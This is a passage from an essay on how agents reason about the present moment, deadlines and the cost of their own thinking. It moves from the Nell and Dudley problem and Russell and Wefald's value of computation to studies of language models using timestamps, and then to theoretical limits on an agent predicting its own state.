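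The claim that the proposal needs little computation applies only to moving NOW. When NOW moves from $t_2$ to $t_3$, the belief that the light is on at $t_2$ no longer triggers anything. The agent has to infer or observe that the light is still on at $t_3$, and do the same for every other state that matters to it. Ismail leaves this to a separate solution to the frame problem.

### Can the robot reason about not knowing the time?

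A robot built this way might not know the clock time. Ismail treats a clock's display as part of the state of the world, so the robot may have no belief about what the clock shows at $*\text{NOW}$. If NOW points to $t_3$, the robot can also believe that the clock shows either 10:00 or 14:00 at $t_3$, and later rule one out. A faulty clock is harder to represent, because Ismail's semantics requires a later time to have a later reading. A clock that shows 12:04 for two minutes violates this, but the designers could drop the requirement without affecting the rules for action.

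To think "I don't know what time it is", the robot also has to represent its own beliefs, and the language Ismail describes has no symbol for belief. Suppose the designers add one and define "the robot doesn't know the time at $t$" as "at $t$, the robot has no belief about what the clock shows at $t$". In the morning, the robot learns that there will be a silent fire drill when the clock shows 14:00, and it calls the time of the drill $d$. When the drill starts, NOW points to a new term, $t_9$. The robot doesn't know that $t_9$ and $d$ are the same moment. It believes that the clock shows 14:00 at $d$, so by the definition it knows the time, even though it has no idea that it is 14:00.

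A better definition would require a belief about the time under the name that NOW points to. But the robot's language cannot mention NOW, so the problem of the unmentionable now returns when the robot thinks about its own ignorance. Morgan (2018) argues in *Temporal indexicals are essential* that explanations of action need indexical attitudes about times, even if they can do without "I". Ismail's agent shows that an agent can act at the right moment without an indexical in the sentences it reasons with. The fire drill suggests that an agent needs some way to refer to the present if it also has to reason about its relation to it.

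The designers could instead add a procedure outside the language that makes the robot look at a clock whenever it has no belief about the reading at $*\text{NOW}$. The robot could then act on its ignorance but not think about it. Ismail's rule for conditional actions already responds to missing beliefs in this way, but it makes the robot do nothing both when it believes the light is off and when it doesn't know whether the light is on, even if it ought to look.

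Lespérance and Levesque's logic distinguishes these cases. By their definition, an agent can achieve a goal with a conditional plan only if it knows whether the condition is true:

$$\text{Can}(\text{if}(\varphi,a,b),\psi)=(\text{Know}(\varphi)\wedge\text{Can}(a,\psi))\vee(\text{Know}(\neg\varphi)\wedge\text{Can}(b,\psi)).$$

Their logic can also express ignorance of the time:

$$\neg\exists t\ \text{Know}(now=t).$$

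If it is 14:00 but, for all the robot knows, it could be 10:00 in the same world, no single $t$ equals $now$ at both indices, so the formula is true. The robot can also know what the clock shows at $d$ without knowing that $now=d$, so the fire drill is not a problem. Another operator evaluates a formula from someone else's position, so the robot could also represent that the professor doesn't know what time it is. In *Sensing actions, time, and concurrency in the situation calculus*, Zimmerbaum and Scherl (2001) keep the distinction between indexical and objective knowledge of time in a theory that also covers sensing and simultaneous actions.

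Still, a robot that can express its ignorance may not notice it. Lespérance and Levesque assume that an agent is aware of what it knows, but not that it is aware of what it doesn't know. A robot switched off overnight could therefore fail to know the time without realising it. Their logic describes what the robot knows but gives it no procedure for finding out what it doesn't know. Active logic has such a procedure, its negative introspection rule, which gives the answer one step late.

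## Acting while the world moves on

An agent that knows what time it is still has to decide when to stop thinking and act. The standard example in active logic is the Nell and Dudley problem, which the computer scientist Drew McDermott first used for reasoning about time. A villain has tied Nell to a railway track, and a train is coming. Dudley has to work out how to save her and do it before the train arrives.

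Suppose the train arrives in 20 steps, the rescue takes 8, and each step of planning takes one. If Dudley stops planning at step $i$, he finishes the rescue at step $i+8$. He needs $i+8\le 20$, so he must stop planning by step 12. Even the best 8-step plan is too late if he finds it at step 13, because he would finish at step 21.

The limit also depends on which plan he ends up with. Suppose that at step 10 he has a workable 8-step plan but suspects there is a 4-step shortcut. If he finds it after searching for 5 more steps, he finishes at step $10+5+4=19$. If he finds nothing in that time, his original plan would end at step 23. He could instead search only until step 12 and then fall back on the original plan. Comparing these options also uses up some of the two steps he has to spare.

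### Planning as an action

In *Stop the World—I Want to Think*, Perlis, Elgot-Drapkin and Miller (1991) argue that planning is itself an action that an agent has to plan. They define an action as something that takes time and is at least partly under the agent's control, so reasoning is an action, as are running and waiting. Someone who intends to go to a shop, compare prices and then decide what to buy has already planned some future reasoning. If they need the item soon, they may plan to compare only a few prices.

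The obvious objection is that this leads to an infinite regress. If Dudley has to plan his planning, he may also have to plan that, and the train will arrive while he is still planning. Perlis and his co-authors reply that people don't always need to plan their planning, and need to go a level higher even less often. They concede that someone who does need several levels will probably miss a tight deadline. Their reply shows that the regress can stop, but doesn't explain where Dudley should stop it.

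Keeping track of the time could lead to a similar regress, since noting that a step has passed could take another step. Step logic avoids this because its clock rule runs in parallel with the other inferences.

Perlis and colleagues argue against relying on faster computers to make planning time negligible. They point out that some problems are undecidable, so a reasoner that waits for every valid conclusion will never finish, however fast it is. They also doubt that a machine small enough to fit in a robot could ever plan arbitrarily fast.

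### Planning against a deadline

In an active logic, the agent can compare its plan with the deadline while it is still working the plan out. Nirkhe, Kraus and colleagues, in *How to (Plan to) Meet a Deadline Between Now and Then*, have Dudley keep a working estimate of time (WET) for each plan. It is the sum of an execution estimate (EET) and a planning estimate (PET):

$$\text{WET}=\text{EET}+\text{PET}.$$

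At each step $i$, Dudley believes $\text{Now}(i)$ and recalculates the estimate. The plan counts as feasible as long as

$$i+\text{WET}\le d,$$

where $d$ is the deadline. If the sum exceeds $d$, he stops refining the plan, though he may return to it later. With a finished 8-step plan and a train at step 20, the sum is 20 at step 12 and 21 at step 13.

For an action that Dudley still has to work out in detail, the planning estimate is normally two steps, one to break the action into simple ones and one to settle when they start and finish. He bases the execution estimate on what he knows about similar actions. For example, he can't see from a distance how the villain tied the ropes. Two familiar knots take 2 steps each to untie, and cutting the ropes takes 8, so he allows 8 steps, brings a knife and decides whether to untie or cut the ropes when he gets there.

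In the simplest case that Nirkhe and her co-authors work through, Nell is 30 paces away and the train will reach her at step 50. Dudley has made and carried out his plan by step 42, but his early estimates are much too low. At step 2 the plan is only to pull Nell off the track, which he estimates will take 2 steps. At step 3 the estimate rises to 7, because he has realised that he must first untie her. It still leaves out the run to the track, and the rescue will go on for another 39 steps. If the train had been due at step 40, he would still have marked the plan as feasible.

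Nirkhe and colleagues also leave any future time spent deciding how to plan out of the estimate, to avoid having to estimate how long estimates take. In their example, Dudley plans to fetch the newspaper on a rainy morning. While he is wondering how to stay dry, the estimate covers only the walk, but $\text{Now}$ keeps advancing. Once he decides to wear a raincoat, the estimate grows to include finding it and putting it on. The method therefore accounts for all the time he has already spent thinking, but it can't predict whether a decision will take longer than the time he has left.

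A logic with a fixed present can't support this kind of check. In *Time-Situated Agency*, Anderson, Josyula and colleagues accept that a fixed present is good enough for reasoning about another agent far away in time. But it is a handicap when an agent reasons about its own current actions, because each inference uses up some of the time left before the deadline.

### The value of computation

The sum of $i$ and WET shows Dudley when a plan has become hopeless, but not whether another step of planning is worth taking. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald addressed this question around 1990 by treating a computation as something with an expected benefit and a cost. In slightly simplified notation, the value of a computation $c$ is

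$$V(c)=E\big[\hat U_c(a_c)-\hat U_c(a)\big]-TC(c).$$

Here $a$ is the action that looks best now, and $a_c$ is the action that will look best after the computation. $\hat U_c$ is the agent's estimate of an action's utility after the computation, $E$ is the average over the computation's possible results, and $TC(c)$ is the utility lost to the delay. The agent runs the computation with the highest value if that value is positive, and otherwise it takes action $a$.

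According to *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), computing is pointless when the time it takes outweighs the gain or when the result cannot make a difference. In the second case, $a_c=a$ and the bracket is zero.

Suppose that at step 10 Dudley has an 8-step plan with a 60 per cent chance of success. If he thinks for two more steps, he has an even chance of finding another 8-step plan with a 90 per cent chance of success. If a rescue is worth 1, the expected improvement is $\tfrac12(0.9-0.6)=0.15$. Waiting until step 12 loses him nothing, so $V=0.15$ and he should go on thinking.

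At step 12, the same two steps of thinking would have negative value, because they would end at step 14, when either plan would be too late. He would lose the full value of the rescue, which is $\tfrac12(0.9)+\tfrac12(0.6)=0.75$ on average. So $V=0.15-0.75=-0.6$, and he should go.

To use the formula, Dudley has to know how long the search will take, how likely it is to change his mind, and how much better the new plan would be, though not which plan he will find. An agent could learn such figures from records of similar calculations. Nirkhe and her co-authors wanted a method for someone with no such records, and their Dudley has never rescued anyone before.

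Russell and Wefald also simplify by valuing each computation as if the agent will act immediately afterwards. This can go wrong when two computations are useful only together. Suppose a second plan is safe only if a rope is long enough and a hook is strong enough, and neither check alone would persuade Dudley to switch. Each check then has an expected improvement of zero, so he skips both, even if doing both would have been well worth the time.

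Evaluating the formula also takes time, and Perlis and his co-authors point out that Russell and Wefald leave out at least some of the planning time. A designer can add a fixed allowance for this time, but the agent then relies on the designer's estimate of how long it will take to decide whether to think.

### The Heating Up game

In Dudley's case, thinking takes only time. In Soares's Heating Up game, it also gives off heat, which can set off the thermometer in the prize box and destroy the prizes. The agent can take a single prize (action $P$) or crack the box open (action $X$). Cracking it open requires a long calculation to reverse a hash, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that the only known way to recover it is to try possible inputs one by one.

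| | The agent stays cool | The agent overheats |
|---|---|---|
| It takes one prize ($P$) | 1 | 0 |
| It cracks the box ($X$) | 10 | 0 |

In a model with fixed input and output channels, the environment is a function of the agent's outputs alone. Two agents might both output $X$ with the correct solution, one after trying billions of inputs and the other from memory. The first should get a reward of 0 and the second 10. But the environment receives $X$ from both, and a function can't return two different rewards for the same input.

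Making heat a second output would not repair the model, because the agent could then choose its heat as freely as its action. The best agent would run an enormous search and output "cool". To prevent this, the model would have to describe how the agent's hardware turns computation into heat, which means treating the agent as part of the environment. Soares notes that whether a clever agent could find the solution without overheating depends on its particular hardware.

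If the agent knows how much heat it produces, it can take that heat into account when deciding how long to think, as Dudley does with time. Suppose there are about a billion ($2^{30}$) possible inputs, and the agent can try a million of them before the thermometer reacts. It should make nearly a million attempts and, if they all fail, take the single prize. Its chance of finding the solution is about 0.1 per cent, so this raises its expected reward from 1 to about 1.008. If it is unsure how much heat each attempt produces, this tiny gain is not worth the risk of losing a guaranteed prize.

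### Language models that receive the time

A language model has no internal clock, so it can learn how much time has passed only from information in its input. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure how well models use this information.

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models recognise that information may be out of date. Its dataset, TicToc, contains 1,864 conversations in 76 settings, ranging from stock markets to archives. In each conversation, the model has already used a tool, and the user then asks a question that the earlier result would answer if nothing had changed. The model can reply from that result or call the tool again. Each conversation has three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. At least five people judged what the model should do in each version, and the researchers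 kept the 3,016 versions with a clear verdict.

The score is the average of how often the model called the tool when people wanted it to and how often it refrained when they didn't. A model that guesses at random, or always calls the tool, scores 50 per cent. The best of 18 models scored just above 55 per cent without timestamps, and none scored above 65 per cent with a timestamp on every message.

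In the second condition the models received timestamps and only had to subtract one from another. Subtraction doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, because stating the length of the gap outright helped little. The Qwen3 models rarely used the timestamps in their written reasoning, where fewer than 4 per cent of the traces contained one.

Cheng and colleagues found that a general reminder to be aware of the time had almost no effect. Detailed instructions with examples helped advanced reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, but few other models. Further training on people's preferences produced large gains in the small open models they tried. All of these models are now old, so the scores don't show how well current models would do.

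*ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) feeds the number of elapsed seconds directly into the internal activations of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, instead of putting it in the text. The researchers kept the original weights fixed and trained only a small set of added ones. A typical question describes a stored result that stays valid for a certain time. The model has to choose from four options, such as reusing the result or refreshing it, and the right choice depends on how many seconds have passed.

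| How the model received the elapsed time | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| The true time, through the hidden channel | 93.1% |
| No time (the hidden channel set to zero) | 55.1% |
| The time from a different question | 33.2% |
| The true time in the text, after training on such text | 98.9% |

The model clearly used the number it received, because when that number came from a different question, the model usually made the choice that would have been right at the time the number indicated. It could not notice the error, and a robot with a stopped clock might not either. Siavoshian and colleagues state that their model does not track time by itself. They also found that ordinary timestamps worked better than the number, and that a few lines of conventional code are more reliable than either for simple checks of this kind.

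### Training in a world that doesn't wait

In both of those studies, the world does not change while the model writes its answer. Schneider and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on versions of the video games Frogger and Snake that keep running while it reasons. In Frogger, a frog has to cross rows of moving cars. The game advances after a fixed number of tokens, between 50 and 400 in the tests, whether or not the model has chosen an action.

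Their training has three parts. The model practises in the running game instead of one that pauses, it receives each new state of the game in the middle of its reasoning, and the game speeds up gradually during training. They compared the result with four alternatives:

- a model trained on games that pause
- a model that acts without reasoning
- AgileThinker, which uses one process for reasoning and another for quick decisions
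- S1, which trains the model to reason within a fixed budget of tokens per move

On the kinds of task used in training, their method earned on average 33 per cent more reward than the strongest alternative without real-time training. On new kinds of task it earned 55 per cent more. These comparisons leave out S1 because it is a simple form of real-time training. S1 performed much better than the other alternatives, and matched their method when the game advanced only every 400 tokens.

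The methods fail in different ways. These are the results for a new Frogger task when the game advances every 50 tokens:

| Training | Won | Lost by a bad move | Lost while still reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| In games that pause | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| With a fixed budget (S1) | 24.2% | 75.8% | 0% |
| In real time, with all three parts | 69.3% | 11.7% | 19.0% |

The first model reasons well but gets run over before it finishes thinking. The second always moves in time but often hasn't thought enough. Only the third has learned to vary how long it thinks, as the value of computation requires. It learned this by trial and error and doesn't calculate anything like $V(c)$.

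This agent also gets its information about time from outside. Each new state that arrives during its reasoning shows it that the world has moved on and how. In Snake, when the game advanced every 200 tokens, adding these updates raised the reward on familiar tasks from 0.56 to 0.94 out of 1. When it advanced every 100 tokens, they raised the reward only from 0.54 to 0.57, and reaching 0.90 required speeding up the game gradually during training. Schneider and his co-authors acknowledge that nobody can slow down the physical world to train an agent this way. They also measured time in tokens, so the agent never had to relate its thinking to seconds.

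### Agents that can check a clock

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, tested much stronger agents on real time. They gave Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra 222 tasks, including exam questions, programming and research, and told them to work for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. The agents could check a clock at any time. In separate tests, the agents had to predict how long a task would take or estimate how long a finished one had taken.

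| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Typical error when predicting its own working time | 2.6 times | 3.8 times | 2.9 times |
| Typical error afterwards, with time cues removed | about 2.6 times | 5.4 times | about 2.6 times |

An error of 2 times means that the estimate was twice or half the true figure. The last row comes from 23 finished tasks. When Sol could see the timestamps and tool durations in its own record, its typical error was 1.07 times. Removing these cues raised the error to 5.4 times. The agents seem to work out elapsed time mostly from clock readings left in their records. They can still make rough estimates without them, because much of the error came from short exam questions. On the other tasks, Sol's typical error without cues was 1.7 times and Astra's was 1.4 times.

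Being able to read a clock didn't guarantee good timing. In one run, the researchers asked Fable to spend 75 seconds on a hard question. It thought for ten minutes before it first checked the time. The clock was accurate, but Fable counted from that first check instead of from when it began, and it answered after 15 minutes.

An agent can also stop on time without having used the time well. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then waited. The longest period they requested for a task was typically 16 times the shortest, but it led to a better score on only about a quarter of the tasks. So on most tasks, the extra computation had no value by Russell and Wefald's standard.

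To apply that standard in advance, an agent has to predict how long its thinking will take. All three agents mostly guessed too high, and Sol did so on 83 per cent of the tasks. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko contrast this with people, who tend to underestimate how long their work will take. If Dudley shared Sol's bias, he would set off early with a mediocre plan because he wrongly believed he had no time to find a better one.

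## Whether an agent can know its own present and future state

To decide when to stop thinking, an agent has to predict facts about itself, such as how long its reasoning will take and whether more of it would change the decision. People who work on embedded agency sometimes remark that an agent can't fit inside its own head. Whether this is true depends on what the agent wants to know about itself:

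- An agent's program is the set of instructions it runs. The delivery robot's program might be a file that stays the same all day.
- Its complete current state is everything about it that can change while the program stays the same, such as the contents of its memory, the line of the program it has reached and the charge in its battery.
- Its future outputs are the things it will go on to do, such as sending a message or turning left.

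An agent can know its whole program, but it can't know its complete current state unless most of the states its parts allow never occur. It can predict many of its own outputs, though no agent can be sure of answering every question about them correctly.

### Eight bits and a three-bit self-model

A machine with eight bits of memory can be in $2^8=256$ states. If three of those bits serve as its self-model, the self-model can take only $2^3=8$ values. Whatever the encoding, these values divide the 256 states into at most eight groups, so an average of 32 states share each value. In a machine with $n$ bits and a self-model of $k$ bits, the average is $2^{n-k}$.

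Adding memory doesn't help, because the added memory has states too. If the designers add eight more bits for a bigger self-model, the machine can be in $2^{16}=65{,}536$ states, but the new self-model can take only 256 values.

This argument assumes that every combination of bits can occur. Suppose instead that the eight new bits stay blank until the machine copies the old eight into them. Right after the copying, the two halves are identical, so only 256 of the 65,536 states are possible. The new half is then enough to work out all sixteen bits, which makes it a complete and correct record of the machine's current state. If the old half then changes, the copy becomes a record of the past, much like the late self-knowledge in step logic. If the machine changes both halves in the same way at every step, the record stays correct, but the sixteen bits hold only eight bits of information.

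### Programs that print their own text

An obvious objection is that a program can contain a full description of itself. Here is an instruction in English that does so:

> Write the following phrase twice, putting the second copy in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, putting the second copy in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the whole instruction. The instruction doesn't have to be longer than itself, because it uses the same phrase once as a command and once as the text to copy.

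Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, gives the general proof. Number all programs, and let $\varphi_i(x)$ be the output of program $i$ on input $x$. For every number $y$ there is a program, number $r(y)$, that ignores its input and prints $y$. A result called the recursion theorem states that for any computable function $r$ of this kind, some program $n$ behaves exactly like program $r(n)$. Therefore

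$$\varphi_n(x)=\varphi_{r(n)}(x)=n\quad\text{for every input }x,$$

and program $n$ prints its own number, from which one can recover its text.

So an agent can store a complete copy of its own program. But the program's text stays the same throughout a run, while the machine's state changes. Like the robot's timetable, the text doesn't show which step is current. A robot with a perfect copy of its program could still be wrong about its battery level and how far along its route it is.

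A fractal can contain exact smaller copies of itself only because it has infinitely many points, so a part can have as many points as the whole, just as there are as many even numbers as whole numbers. An agent with finite memory cannot contain a perfect model of a world bigger than itself in this way, because any part of a finite memory has fewer possible states than the whole. Even with infinite memory, the agent's copy would have to match the rest of the world at all times, as in the sixteen-bit machine with two identical halves. If the rest can vary while the copy stays the same, the copy is no longer a complete record.

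### Measuring a system from inside

In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, Breuer (1995) proves a version of this last point without counting bits. He shows that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it.

Let $s$ be a state of the whole system and $R(s)$ the state of the observer within it. The observer can only record what it finds out in its own state, so if two different states $s$ and $s'$ have $R(s)=R(s')$, it can't tell them apart. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains that such pairs exist in classical physics because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom (independent ways to vary) than the system it belongs to.

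The theorem therefore assumes that the observer is only a part of the system and that something in the rest of the system can vary without changing the observer. It holds in classical and quantum physics, whether or not events are random. It limits what the robot can know about itself only if the observing part is smaller than the robot, as a self-model is. If the self-model doesn't register the temperature of the left wheel, it can't distinguish two states of the robot that differ only in that temperature. The robot may learn the temperature from a sensor a moment later, but by then something else will have changed.

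*Quantum measurements, Information, and Dual States Representations* accepts Breuer's theorem for both kinds of physics but rejects some of his conclusions about what an observer can see of a quantum measurement it takes part in. This disagreement does not affect the case of the robot and its wheel.

Svozil gives another argument, which assumes that an agent cannot measure itself without changing what it measures. In classical physics, the agent could make this change as small as it liked, for instance by attaching a very light measuring device to a very heavy object. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum, because any measurement exchanges at least one quantum. This limits precision, but by far too little to matter for a battery gauge. The limit from the counting argument is much more serious for a robot, and it applies even if measurement changes nothing.

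An outside observer with enough memory could record everything about the robot. According to *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, a second observer can check whether the first observes perfectly, but it cannot check this about itself. A third observer added to check the second has the same problem.

### Doing the opposite of what one predicts

Even a robot that knows its own program may not be able to predict what it will do. Svozil stresses that a machine can be fully deterministic and still unpredictable, because no general method can work out from a program's text whether the program will ever stop.

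The most direct way for the robot to predict its decision is to run a copy of its own program. If making this prediction is part of the program, the copy will also run a copy, and so on without end. If the whole decision takes $T$ steps, simulating it step by step takes at least $T$ steps, which leaves no time to act on the result. This rules out only full simulation, so a robot whose program ends with "whatever happens, go left" can still predict that it will go left by reading the last line.

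No shortcut can help the robot predict its own choice if it also always does the opposite of what it predicts. Whichever corridor it predicts it will take at a fork, it takes the other one, so the prediction is wrong. This is a diagonal argument, the method Georg Cantor used to show that no list contains all the real numbers.

Let $f(p)$ be what the robot does after predicting $p$. A prediction is correct if $f(p)=p$, which makes $p$ a fixed point of $f$.

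| What the robot does after predicting | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| It takes the other corridor | None |
| It goes left in any case | "Left" |
| It takes the corridor it predicted | Both "left" and "right" |

Demski and Garrabrant describe the same difficulty with a map. A mapmaker has to draw the final route of an unfinished road, but the builders will see the map and build the road somewhere else. An ordinary map can be accurate because the land doesn't change while the mapmaker works. Here, "because the map is in the world, different maps create different worlds", and none of these worlds matches its map.

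One suggested solution is to randomise. If the builders toss a coin whenever the map favours neither of two routes, a map that gives each route a probability of one half is correct. Game theorists treat rock-paper-scissors similarly, with each player choosing each move with probability one third, and mathematical devices called reflective oracles apply the idea to reasoning about programs. But the mapmaker still doesn't know which route the road will take, and the solution works only if the builders agree to toss the coin.

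Fixed points also matter for the robot's timetable, which lists where the robot will be. A correct timetable can always exist if the robot doesn't see it, but if the robot reads it, the timetable can be correct only if the robot's movements then match it.

### Popper and MacKay

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a predicting machine cannot predict all of its own future states, even in a world that obeys classical physics. One reason he gave was that learning a prediction can change what the machine does, and another was that the machine needs time to describe its own state. Popper compared the machine to Tristram Shandy, the hero of an eighteenth-century novel, who writes his autobiography more slowly than he lives it.

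Ten years later the physicist Donald MacKay applied a similar argument to people. Suppose a scientist can read your brain and work out exactly what state it will be in when you choose between tea and coffee. Believing something changes your brain, so a forecast that would be correct if you never heard it stops being correct once you believe it. The scientist could allow for this and produce a forecast that will be correct if you believe it. But that forecast will be incorrect if you don't, so you would not be mistaken to reject it. MacKay concluded that you would never be both right to accept a complete forecast of your choice and wrong to reject it, even if your brain is as mechanical as a clock.

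MacKay's adjusted forecast is a fixed point. He assumes that one might exist, and fixed points often do. The economist Herbert Simon pointed out in 1954 that pollsters can allow for the effect of their own polls, provided that voters respond smoothly. For example, if a forecast of $p$ per cent for a candidate leads to a result of $60-0.2p$ per cent, a forecast of 50 per cent will be right. The robot at the fork has no middle option because it has to go either left or right. A prediction's effect on what it predicts therefore makes self-prediction impossible only if no prediction would remain true once the agent had made it.

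### Inference devices

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) calls earlier arguments of this kind "quite informal". He rejects one argument's claim that a prediction can't account for the effect of someone learning it, because control engineers routinely make predictions that do. His own result is about guaranteed correctness in observing and remembering as well as predicting.

Let $U$ be the set of all complete histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An inference device is a pair of functions on $U$. The setup $X(u)$ is how somebody has configured the device in history $u$, including which question it has to answer. The conclusion $Y(u)$ is its answer, 1 for yes or −1 for no. The device infers a quantity $\Gamma$ if for each possible value $\gamma$ there is a setup $x$, one that occurs in at least one history, such that

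$$Y(u)=1 \iff \Gamma(u)=\gamma\qquad\text{in every history with }X(u)=x.$$

One can set the device up to correctly answer any question of the form "is $\Gamma$ equal to $\gamma$?"

No device can infer its own conclusion. To do so, it would need a setup for the question "is your answer no?", and in every history with that setup it would have to answer yes exactly when it answers no, which is impossible. So for every device, there is at least one yes-or-no question that it isn't guaranteed to answer correctly, whatever its setup.

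This question about the device can be turned into one about the wider world. Suppose a computer in a deterministic universe displays an answer at 14:00. Let $H$ be the set of states that the universe could be in at 15:00 if the display shows "yes" at 14:00. The computer is asked whether the universe will be outside $H$ at 15:00. Either answer is wrong, because the universe will be in $H$ if the computer displays "yes" and outside $H$ if it displays "no". Wolpert notes that this is true even if the computer has unlimited power and any amount of time, and even if its program contains the correct answer. The argument does not depend on chaos or quantum randomness.

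The theorem that no two devices can infer each other requires the extra condition that any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. If robots 7 and 8 could infer each other, we could set up robot 7 to give the same answer as robot 8, and robot 8 to give the opposite of robot 7's answer. The condition allows both setups at once, but then the two answers would have to be both the same and different. So if two robots meet this condition, at least one of them cannot predict the other with certainty.

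The main assumption is in the definition of inferring, which requires a device to be able to answer a question in both its positive and its negative form. A device that always displays "yes" answers "is your answer yes?" correctly every time, but the proof needs the negative question, "is your answer no?" Wolpert defends the requirement by arguing that a scientist who has really observed something could answer any yes-or-no question about it. That seems right for a scientist reading a thermometer, but the requirement is more demanding when the question is about the answer itself.

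The result also covers only the worst case. A device might still answer nearly every useful question correctly, and Wolpert proves that for any single quantity, some possible device infers it. He therefore says that Pierre-Simon Laplace was wrong only "in a limited sense". In the early nineteenth century, Laplace had imagined an intelligence that knew the position of every particle and could calculate the entire future. Wolpert's argument does not rule out such an intelligence if it is outside the universe.

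### Interference and the open future

In *The Open Universe*, Ismael uses arguments of this kind to explain why the future seems open to us and the past seems fixed. Her first example is a computer that stores every fact its designers can find. Somebody asks it whether the answer it is about to display is "no". It can't answer truthfully, although any other computer could, and so could this one at any other time.

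Ismael calls this interference. In her *Author Response to Commentaries* (2024), she distinguishes it from two other obstacles to knowledge:

| Obstacle | Example | Is there a fact that doesn't depend on the attempt to know it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | A wall blocks the view | Yes |
| Disturbance | Somebody opens the fridge to see whether the light inside is on | Yes, the state of the light before the door opened |
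| Interference | The computer has to say whether its answer will be "no" | No, because giving the answer settles it |

The awkward question is hard to separate from the others because their answers may also depend on what the computer displays. For example, a camera may record the screen, or somebody may read the answer and tell a friend. The more closely the computer's surroundings are connected, the harder it is to isolate the problem.

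People are in a similar position when they think about their own actions. What you will do usually depends on what you decide, so you have to predict your decision to predict your action. Your evidence about the decision stops mattering once you decide. You can also use any prediction of your behaviour as a reason to do something else. Ismael concludes that an embedded agent's picture of the world has "an essential incompleteness", which more information could not remove.

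Interference can also be positive, as when the robot takes whichever corridor it predicts it will take. Either prediction would be correct, so evidence can't favour one over the other. The robot has to choose, and its prediction is the same thing as a decision. Ismael gives the example of a chess program that can calculate how a game between two other programs will go, even if one of them is an exact copy of itself. When it tries to calculate its own game, it reaches its own next move and can't continue until it has decided what that move will be.

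Self-reference works the same way in both directions of time, so it does not distinguish the future from the past. The difference comes from thermodynamics. Because the early universe was highly ordered, events leave traces after them but not before them, as a walk along a beach leaves footprints. The effects of our decisions therefore spread into the future, where they interfere with what we try to predict. Rovelli, in *Comment on Jenann Ismael's "The Open Universe"*, supports this account and stresses that the paradoxical questions are not essential to it. The future is open to a chess program simply because its own deliberation is one of the causes of what happens next.

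Shrapnel, Evans and Milburn (2023), in *Stepping down from mere appearance*, describe a physical model of such an agent. It has parts that act on the world, parts that sense it, and a learning machine that predicts what the agent will sense after each action. When a prediction fails, the learning machine adjusts itself. To learn, it has to match each sensation with the action it followed, and this matching puts the sensations in order without a clock. The agent would learn just as well if it acted at random times. It could therefore keep track of the order of events without knowing how long anything took.

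### What interference shows about time

Ismael writes that an agent inside the universe is right to see the world as coming into being as the agent experiences it. She means this as more than an account of how things seem to us. Several commentators doubt that interference can support this claim.

David Braddon-Mitchell and Kristie Miller object that even if a process of deliberation can't predict its own result except by reaching it, other processes can. Ismael replies that their predictions are certain to be correct only if they are kept secret, because anyone who hears a prediction can act against it. She grants that people often predict their own choices correctly, by choosing to do what they predicted. This concession weakens the claim that the future can't be known. A robot that has firmly decided to take the lift at 14:05 can know that it will, barring accidents, even though its own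 decision makes this true.

Huw Price imagines angels who watch the world and represent themselves in it, but never intervene and so have nothing to decide. He thinks Ismael's explanation also needs the fact that agents deliberate in one direction of time, and that by "the future" we mean the direction in which we deliberate. Ismael agrees that deliberation requires more than self-reference, but thinks physics explains its direction, because deliberation evolved to use the traces that events leave behind.

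She also has an argument from relativity. Nothing travels faster than light, so only some past events can have affected an agent by a given moment. Even in a deterministic theory, complete knowledge of those events leaves more than one future possible, because influences that haven't reached the agent yet may still arrive. So the future isn't open just because we see the world in too little detail. But this argument doesn't involve interference, and a description of the whole of space and time would still contain only one future for the agent.

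Zhu raises the objection that bears most directly on time, which is that Ismael wrongly infers that a fact is unstable because our representation of it is. Zhu argues that someone can repeatedly change their mind about a future event while the event itself stays as it is. Ismael rejects the charge because representing the world is itself something that happens in the world, so we can't separate the instability of our predictions from the events they influence.

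Ismael is right that we can't separate them, but it doesn't follow that the events are unsettled. A timeless description could include the entries "14:00, the robot predicts that it will go left" and "14:01, the robot goes right", and both can be true. The robot can't hold a correct prediction at 14:00, but the description can include that fact about the robot too. Ismael accepts that interference causes no contradiction at the level of physics, and she says she is not claiming that time itself flows. She rejects the idea that the view from outside shows how things really are and the agent's view is an illusion. One can agree that the agent's view is not an illusion and still hold that there is exactly one future.

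Memory gives a further reason to doubt that limits on prediction make the future open. Wolpert's theorem applies to recording devices as well as to predictors, so for every such device there is a question about the past that it can't be sure of answering correctly. Nobody concludes from this that the past is open. If the future is open in a way that the past is not, the reason must be that agents can influence the future, not that they can't represent it completely.

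## Probabilities about one's own probabilities

An agent that may not be able to answer every question about itself can still assign probabilities to the possible answers. Suppose the delivery robot wants to know whether it will take the lift at 14:05. It has a copy of its program and knows all the inputs, so it could find the answer by calculation alone, but it hasn't finished the calculation.

The robot's uncertainty about the answer is logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes this from empirical uncertainty with the example of a computer whose program we know. We might be unsure of its output because a coin toss we didn't see determined the input. That uncertainty is empirical, and thinking can't resolve it. If the program instead computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, our uncertainty is logical, and we can find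 the answer by thinking alone.

Standard probability theory does not allow the second kind of uncertainty. One of its rules is that if $A$ implies $B$, then $B$ is at least as probable as $A$. Suppose the digit is a 7. In logic, anything implies a mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. Anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must then be certain that the digit is a 7. A reasoner that obeyed the rule would already know the result of every calculation.

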